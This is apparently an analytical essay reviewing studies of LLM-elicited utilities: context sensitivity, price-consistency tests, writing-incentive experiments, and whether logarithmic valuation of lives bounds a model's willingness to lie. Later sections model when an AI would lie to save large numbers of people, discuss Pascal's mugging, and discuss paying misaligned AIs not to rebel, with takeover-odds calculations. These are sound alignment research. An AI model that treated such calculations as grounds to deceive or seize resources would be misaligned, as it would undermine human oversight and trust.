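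The broad ranking of outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But about 61 per cent of outcomes moved by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. The average correlation was lower, at 0.88, for outcomes about human life. These all concern a single death or a single year of healthy life in some region, so small changes in utility are enough to reorder them.

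A companion experiment, in which models compared 15 countries on traits such as democracy and "better vibes", helps to explain why Mazeika and colleagues found so much stability. Paraphrasing the prompts significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 10 per cent of tests, while changing the context did so in 37 per cent. A model can therefore be robust to rewording and still answer differently when its answer serves a different purpose. *Utility Engineering* could not detect this with its coding logs, because they were unrelated to the choice that followed.

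The study also reports that exchange rates between outcomes shift with context. The researchers calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's fitted utility by the other's, with "no change" as zero, then divided the largest rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The typical pair varied by a factor of 2.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied the most (3.68) and Llama 3.1 8B the least (1.69). For a life compared with $1 million or $100 million, the typical factor was 1.89, and the researchers conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double with context.

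That conclusion holds only if the utility of money is proportional to the amount. Suppose instead that utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of dollars, so that $1 million has a utility of 6, and that saving a life also has a utility of 6 in one context. If the life's utility is 1.89 times as high in another context, it becomes 11.3, and the equivalent sum rises from $1 million to about $220 billion. Ratios are also erratic when an outcome's utility is close to zero. If receiving $1 has a utility of 0.02 in one context and 0.1 in another, every ratio that involves it can change fivefold, even though its utility has barely changed. This may explain some of the extreme changes in the most variable tenth of pairs, where the ratio changed by a factor of more than 22 on average.

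The number of lives in these outcomes is always one, so the study can't show whether a model's sensitivity to the number of lives changes with context. The sums of money vary, and the researchers have released the fitted utilities, so someone could compare the five money curves for each model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about money suggest that those curves could differ a lot. Its rankings of gains and debts correlated at only 0.60 between the two most dissimilar contexts, mainly because it ranked debts higher when writing for Reddit. This may be because a story about owing money makes a better Reddit post. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expects.

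Some of the variation probably comes from the reasoning that models write before answering. When Qwen3 30B had to answer immediately, the typical factor by which its exchange rates varied fell from 2.33 to 1.36. But the factor for money and lives stayed at about 1.8. Context also affected Llama 3.3 70B's choices between countries at least as often without reasoning as with it.

### One dollar value for each item

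A direct way to test magnitudes is to ask for them in two ways and compare the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this for flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences. In one type of question, they asked for the highest price the user would pay for an item. In the other, they presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

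Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. The user would then gain $100 from buying A and $150 from buying B, so B's price could rise by $50 before the user became indifferent between the flights. If the model is shown both flights and estimates that B's price could rise by only $20, no fixed dollar values for the two flights fit all three answers.

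For every model, Ford and colleagues could reject the claim that one set of dollar values explained all its answers. They let each item have any value, so a wrong assumption about how users value legroom or location can't explain this result. They also averaged 15 answers to each question and allowed for the remaining random variation. The table gives the typical error left by the best-fitting values, as a percentage of the average price.

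| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The errors for flights and apartments are small. An error of 4 per cent would hardly affect a test of whether a value rises threefold or ten-thousandfold. The errors for hotels are much larger, but the hotel questions used only three rooms at three prices, so the domains are not directly comparable.

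Most of the disagreement was between questions about one item and questions about two, which resembles the contrast between separate and joint evaluation. Yet the two methods clearly favoured opposite items in only 2 to 13 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. Each model's answers were usually consistent about which item was better but often differed on how much better it was.

They also compared direct answers about two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through an intermediate offer. The two differed significantly in 6 per cent of cases for Qwen and 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. In a small test with four paths, splitting the change into eight or 16 steps produced larger average errors than splitting it into two. Fitted utility curves could have a similar problem, because the distance between one life and 1,000 also comes largely from adding up closer comparisons.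 But those curves are based on how often each option is chosen instead of on dollar amounts, so the errors may not build up in the same way.

The results do not show that the models lack consistent values of their own, because every question was about what a described user would pay. A model with consistent values could still predict that a person would answer inconsistently. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for. The test also assumes that a dollar matters equally to the user at every price, which may not hold for a user with a tight budget, even one who is not confused. The study is a reason not to treat a model's answer to one question about money as a general measure of value, but it is only indirect evidence about how models value lives.

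### From forced choices to free answers

Even a stable valuation might not affect what a model does outside the questions used to measure it. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if they could save only one, and checking how often the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option in over 60 per cent of cases, and models with more general knowledge tended to choose it more often (a correlation of 0.87). Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions.

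Agreement of 60 per cent is more impressive the more possible answers there were, but the description of the test does not give that number. A more basic limitation is that both parts of the test ask the model what it would choose. The agreement therefore shows that a preference can hold when the model writes out its answer instead of giving a single letter, but not that the preference affects a task with another purpose. The test also considers only the top option, so it can't measure how strongly the model preferred it.

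In a related experiment, Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by training Llama 3.1 8B to match a simulated citizen assembly, in which another model played people with profiles from US census data. On new questions, the trained model agreed with the assembly 90.6 per cent of the time, up from 73.2 per cent. Its free answers matched its highest-utility outcome in 30.0 per cent of cases, down from 36.6 per cent before training. A larger fall would be likely if the training had changed the utilities but not the free answers, so it may have changed both, or it may have barely changed the utilities for things like paintings.

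### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes covered four domains: political policies, and lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The preferences were highly coherent by the usual standard, since the utilities predicted held-out choices with accuracy averaging 0.944 and reaching at least 0.889 for every model and domain.

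The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models picked the better of the two texts without seeing which outcome the sponsor had promised to fund. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 pairs of texts.

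They ran three other comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges would notice. The first added a plea about the importance of the competition and the need to perform well. The second called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". The third compared a competition that promised money to a harmful cause with one that had no stated prize. The table shows how often the first text in each comparison won, excluding ties.

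| Comparison | Essays | Grant summaries | Failure reports | Translations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no stated prize | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

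The preferred outcome had almost no effect. Its overall win rate was 51.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is consistent with a small benefit but not with one as large as the plea's. It produced no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea did so in 25 of them.

The size of the stake made no visible difference either. If models worked harder for outcomes they valued more, essays written for the preferred outcome should have won more often when its utility was much higher than the alternative's. Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend. The models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays did not help.

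Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings, and their results support this well. They also write that preferences measured this way "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives", but four writing tasks are not enough to establish such a broad claim.

### How defenders of elicited utilities can reply

An agent can care about an outcome without working harder for it. A translator may have strong views about which charity receives her fee and still translate every document as well as she can. Similarly, developers train models to give good answers whatever the reason for the request, so a model's preferences might affect what it recommends rather than how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues that is consistent with this explanation. It found that models' preferences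 predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. However, giving donation advice is quite similar to making the forced choices used to measure the preferences.

The plea for effort weakens this reply, because it shows that the models were not already writing as well as they could. People weigh the value of a prize against the effort of winning it, but a model gives up nothing obvious by writing a better essay, so even a weak preference might be enough to make it write one. A defender could answer that the plea is an instruction, and that developers train models to follow instructions. The plea also changed the texts in ways that the judges liked, adding 17 words to the average essay and 66 to the average failure report. A model could want to win without knowing that longer entries would do better.

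The models wrote worse when the same kind of sponsor promised money to a harmful cause, so they did not simply ignore the prize, as they might have if they had not believed in the sponsor. But the poorer texts could be a mild form of refusal rather than a result of weighing outcomes, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject.

Defenders can also point out that Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, and that they accept preferences could guide behaviour in other models or settings. Utilities and free answers agree more closely in more capable models, so stronger models might respond to incentives that had no effect on the seven tested, although no one has yet shown that they do.

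The effect of context is arguably compatible with stable values. A choice made for a news article can be seen as a different choice from one made for a Reddit post, people adapt what they say to their audience without losing their values, and the models' broad ranking stayed much the same. But if valuations depend on the task, a curve fitted to answers to neutral prompts describes only those answers. A researcher who wants to predict how a model will act while running a hospital's schedule has to measure its choices in that setting.

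A more decisive experiment would put the choice inside a longer task and vary the numbers. For example, a model managing a simulated relief agency could decide where to send its last rescue flight, without being asked what it prefers. If its fitted curves imply that it values one person in region A as much as ten in region B, it should send the flight to B only when that would save more than ten times as many people. If it instead always saves the most people, the curves do not describe how it acts, even if they predict its answers to forced choices well.

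## From a fitted curve to an unbounded drive

A model with a logarithmic value function gains some value from every further life, however many it has already saved. It is tempting to conclude that a large enough emergency would make such a model do anything. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model values saving N lives at a ln N + b, where a is the slope of the curve.
2. A logarithm has no upper limit.
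3. The model chooses its actions by this valuation.
4. Other considerations, such as honesty, have a fixed weight.
5. So if enough lives are at stake, the model will lie to save them.

The fitted curve comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who also claim that the outputs of AIs "are shaped by utility maximization". Zhou and Ackerman describe the worry that preferences like these could be unintended goals. No published study appears to combine these steps or to test whether a model's fitted utilities for lives have an upper limit. The reasoning and calculations below are therefore original, except where a source is cited.

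### Beyond the tested numbers

The first premise may be false, because errors in a model's choices can produce a logarithmic fit even when the model values every life equally. If the premise is true of the quantities tested, the published curves for years of healthy life still cover only two powers of ten, while the range from one life to the world's eight billion people covers almost ten.

A small departure from the logarithm can matter a great deal over that distance. A curve from the power family with an exponent of −0.05, scaled to start at the same rate as the logarithm, has a total gain only 11 per cent smaller at 100 lives, but its gain never exceeds 20 times the slope. If honesty has a weight of 21 times the slope, a valuer with the logarithmic curve lies once 1.3 billion lives are at stake, while a valuer with the power curve won't lie for any number of lives.

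The range of the fitted utilities also gives reason to doubt that the fitted slope continues. If utility rises by 2 units over a hundredfold range, as in the earlier example, the slope is 0.43, and going from one life to eight billion would add 9.9 units. Yet Mazeika and colleagues say their fitted utilities lie on a scale from −3 to 3, and their main set of outcomes includes an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. This comparison is only suggestive because separate fits have separate scales. A single fit that included the deaths of one person, a million people and everyone alive would allow a proper comparison.

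### How far a logarithm rises

The second premise is true, but a logarithm rises so slowly that its lack of an upper limit may never matter. From one life to eight billion, a logarithmic value rises by 22.8 times its slope, while N^0.3 grows about 935-fold and a proportional value grows eight-billion-fold.

Suppose a model can save N people by lying but only one by telling the truth. The table shows how large N must be before the model lies. All three value functions start at one life and rise at the same initial rate, and the weight of honesty is a multiple of that rate.

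| Weight of honesty | N | N^0.3 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 148 |
| 10 | 11 | 102 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 21 | 656 | 485 million |
| 22.8 | 24 | 957 | 8 billion |
| 30 | 31 | 2,154 | 10.7 trillion |

For a logarithmic valuer, no number of living people can outweigh a consideration worth more than 22.8 times the slope, even though the logarithm is unbounded. A proportional valuer would give up a consideration just above that threshold for 24 people.

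How strong a preference 22.8 slopes represents depends on how steep the curve is. If every outcome has a spread of 1, a model with a slope of 0.1 chooses to save ten people rather than one in only 56 per cent of its answers. For this model, 22.8 slopes is 2.28 units of utility, which is enough to make it prefer an honest rescue to an otherwise identical dishonest one in 95 per cent of answers. That is a fairly ordinary preference for honesty, yet the model would split its answers evenly between telling the truth while saving one person and lying to save everyone on Earth, solely because it is nearly indifferent to how many people die.

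### Future people and long shots

If people who do not yet exist count, an act can save more than the eight billion now alive. Outweighing honesty, if it has a weight of 25 slopes, would take a rescue of about 72 billion people. At about 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in the next 550 years or so. An act that prevented human extinction could therefore outweigh honesty for a model that counted all of them.

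How much a model values future people depends on how steeply it discounts the future. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and the curve fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life 550 years away counts for 0.4 per cent as much as a present one, whereas under a hyperbolic curve that starts at about the same rate it counts for 15 per cent as much. However, choices about money over five years are a poor guide to how a model would value lives five centuries away.

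A claim about the far future is also uncertain, and under expected value theory the model multiplies value by probability. Suppose honesty has a weight of 5 slopes, and lying has some chance of saving a huge population but saves only one person if it fails. The table shows the chance of success above which the model lies. The larger populations are hypothetical.

| People saved if the plan works | Logarithm | N^0.3 | N |
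|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 22% | 0.16% | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 1 trillion | 18% | 0.04% | 1 in 200 billion |
| 10^30 | 7% | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 2 × 10^29 |

Even with 10^30 lives at stake, the model with a logarithmic value function would lie only if the chance of success were at least 7 per cent. A model with a bounded value function may still act on much smaller chances. If its value function is close to proportional up to a trillion lives and only then levels off, it would lie for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone alive. For the stakes a model is likely to face, the curvature of its value function matters more than whether the function has a limit.

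### The weight of honesty

The fourth premise treats honesty as a fixed quantity that the model adds to the value of the lives, but the weight of honesty might grow with the stakes. Deceiving a government about a pandemic is a worse lie than flattering a friend, and a model might give it more weight. If that weight rises with the logarithm of the number of people affected, at least as steeply as the value of saving them, the value of saving them never overtakes it.

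Honesty might also be a rule that no benefit can override. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities are an awkward way to represent moral rules, which they say "can be encoded only by contorting the utility representation with infinite values". That claim is too strong for a bounded value function, because any finite weight above the bound works as an absolute rule. It is also too strong for choices between guaranteed rescues of living people, because the number of people is limited and a logarithmic valuer needs only a weight above 22.8 times the slope.

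Under expected utility theory, if lying has infinite negative weight, a one-in-a-billion risk of saying something false outweighs any rescue, and the model can hardly say anything. A developer who wants an absolute rule would do better to have the model discard dishonest options first, then choose among the rest by their outcomes.

The effect of a fixed weight on honesty also depends on how many lives the honest option already saves. If that option saves one person, a logarithmic valuer whose weight on honesty is 5 times its slope and a proportional valuer whose weight is 147 lives both start to lie when lying would save about 148 lives.

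Suppose that both models run a relief programme that will save 40,000 people, and that falsifying a report would raise this to 60,000. The proportional valuer lies, because it values 20,000 further lives far more than 147. The logarithmic valuer values the increase at only 0.4 slopes, and would not lie unless doing so could save about 5.9 million people.

### From valuing to acting

The third premise is that the model has a consequentialist drive, a tendency to choose actions by the value of their expected outcomes. The evidence for this is weak. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, the texts that models wrote for preferred and dispreferred outcomes showed no reliable difference in any measured feature, from length to argument depth.

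*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models act as if value had no limit. The researchers offered 28 models a version of Bernoulli's coin game, with prizes starting at $2, and asked each model the most it would pay to play. The models had to answer with a single number, and most ran with their reasoning mode off. The median bid was $20 at a temperature of zero and $10 at a higher temperature, and only two or three models gave an infinite bid.

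Bernoulli's logarithm is unbounded and still gives the game a modest price, so a low bid is not evidence of a limit. It may not reflect a value function at all. When Huang and colleagues stopped the game after 20 tosses, its expected payoff became $21, and 25 or 26 of the models bid in line with that figure. The full game pays at least as much as the shortened one however the coin lands, so nobody who prefers more money to less should bid less for it. Yet at the higher temperature at least half the models bid $10 or less for the full game, so at least 12 must have bid less for it than for the shortened one. No value function of any shape explains both bids. The models probably gave a conventional answer to the famous puzzle and calculated the expected payoff when it was finite.

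The models also became less cautious when the prompt specified how much money they had, either $100 or $10,000. Huang and colleagues classed 13 of the 28 models as bidding nearly all of that money. Telling the models to imagine being human reduced such extreme responses across the variants of the game, but most response patterns stayed the same. These results show that a model can look cautious in one prompt and follow expected value in the next. They concern money and short answers, so they do not show how a model would treat claims about billions of lives.

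### Why flat answers may not protect anyone

An agent at work rarely considers one outcome in isolation. It compares plans, often at length, and the two models that rated sums of money side by side rated them almost proportionally. A flat curve therefore shouldn't be treated as a safety feature. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models construct a valuation when asked, rather than retrieving it from a fixed stored function. If so, a curve fitted to quick answers does not limit what the same model will do after ten pages of reasoning.

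An agent might compare two vaccination plans in a spreadsheet. It calculates a total for each plan from the number of people, the chance of success and the cost, then recommends the plan with the higher total. The spreadsheet gives the millionth life the same weight as the first. The agent's snap judgements may be logarithmic, but they affect the recommendation only if they change a number in the spreadsheet or lead the agent to override the result.

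Models trained to reason followed the numbers more closely, both in gambles over money and in dilemmas about self-driving cars. A contributor to *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, an online discussion of the later experiments, overstates Mazeika's remark about reasoning and exchange rates by taking it to mean that the effect disappears entirely in reasoning models. If reasoning moves those rates towards 1 by making models more responsive to numbers, it would reduce unfairness between groups but also weaken the protection that a flat curve provides.

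In Raiyan's donation experiments, reasoning helped only when the prompt included a question about lives saved per dollar. An agent instructed to do the most good has a similar prompt built into its task.

### Sensitivity and a limit

People who ask a model for advice on triage, charity or policy need it to take into account how many people are affected. Suppose a health ministry can fund one programme that will certainly save 1,000 people, or another that has an even chance of saving 100,000 and otherwise saves one. A model that values outcomes by the natural logarithm of lives saved would recommend the first, although the second saves 50 times as many people on average. Its advice is also easy to distort. A tenfold difference in lives changes its valuation by 2.3 times the fitted slope, so a preference for a familiar charity that is slightly stronger than this would outweigh the difference.

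The argument for a limit is that someone may lie to the model about the numbers, or the model may get them wrong. For example, a user might claim that a trillion lives depend on the model revealing a password, which philosophers would call a case of Pascal's mugging. Suppose such a claim has a one-in-two chance of being true for ten lives, and the chance halves with each tenfold increase in the number. If the model values lives proportionally, the expected number of lives rises fivefold each time, so the user can always persuade the model by naming a big enough number. If it values them logarithmically, the expected value falls from 1.15 slopes for a claim about ten lives to 0.02 for a claim about ten billion.

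A proportional valuer could instead protect itself by becoming at least ten times more doubtful whenever the claimed number rises tenfold. This would not change its advice on well-documented cases. But it would need extraordinary evidence to accept a true warning about a worldwide disaster, and it would have to estimate tiny probabilities accurately. A limit on value gives some protection even when those estimates are wrong.

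Marks and Vollberg describe a related "alignment dilemma" for financial agents. An agent that maximises expected value may take risks its user finds unacceptable, while one that follows the user's preferences will not make the choices decision theory recommends. They say that choosing between the two is a normative question with no neutral answer. The dilemma is sharper for lives than for money, because it is much harder to defend valuing each additional life less than the last.

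Developers might avoid part of the conflict by separating what an AI wants for itself from how it advises others. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research non-profit Forethought, argues for training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its utility follows a power curve starting at zero, this choice requires an exponent below about 0.76, and such a curve still rises without limit. The paper argues that if the AI turned out to be misaligned, people could often pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a smaller chance of taking over.

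The protection depends on rebellion being risky. An AI that values N dollars at N^0.3 and has an even chance of seizing $1 trillion would settle for a guaranteed $99 billion or so. If its chance were 99 per cent, it would want about $967 billion. Forethought accepts that rebellion isn't risky enough for AIs that are nearly certain to succeed, but expects it to be for earlier, weaker ones. A reader objected that if the weaker AIs settle, there will be no failed early rebellion to serve as a warning, and the first attempt will come when nobody can stop it. The reply was that an AI that reveals its misalignment in exchange for payment gives the same warning without the damage.

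Some unintended preferences may take even fewer resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a forum essay, gives the example of an AI that seeks reward and argues that developers should consider satisfying such preferences as long as they do not catch the AI behaving dangerously. A preference like this works like a value function with a low limit.

Neither proposal would easily contain an AI whose unintended aim was to save as many lives as possible. If it could save one more person for every $5,000 it acquired, and valued lives in proportion to their number, it would also value money in proportion to the amount until there was no one left to save. Training it to want less money for itself would not help, because it would want the money to save other people.
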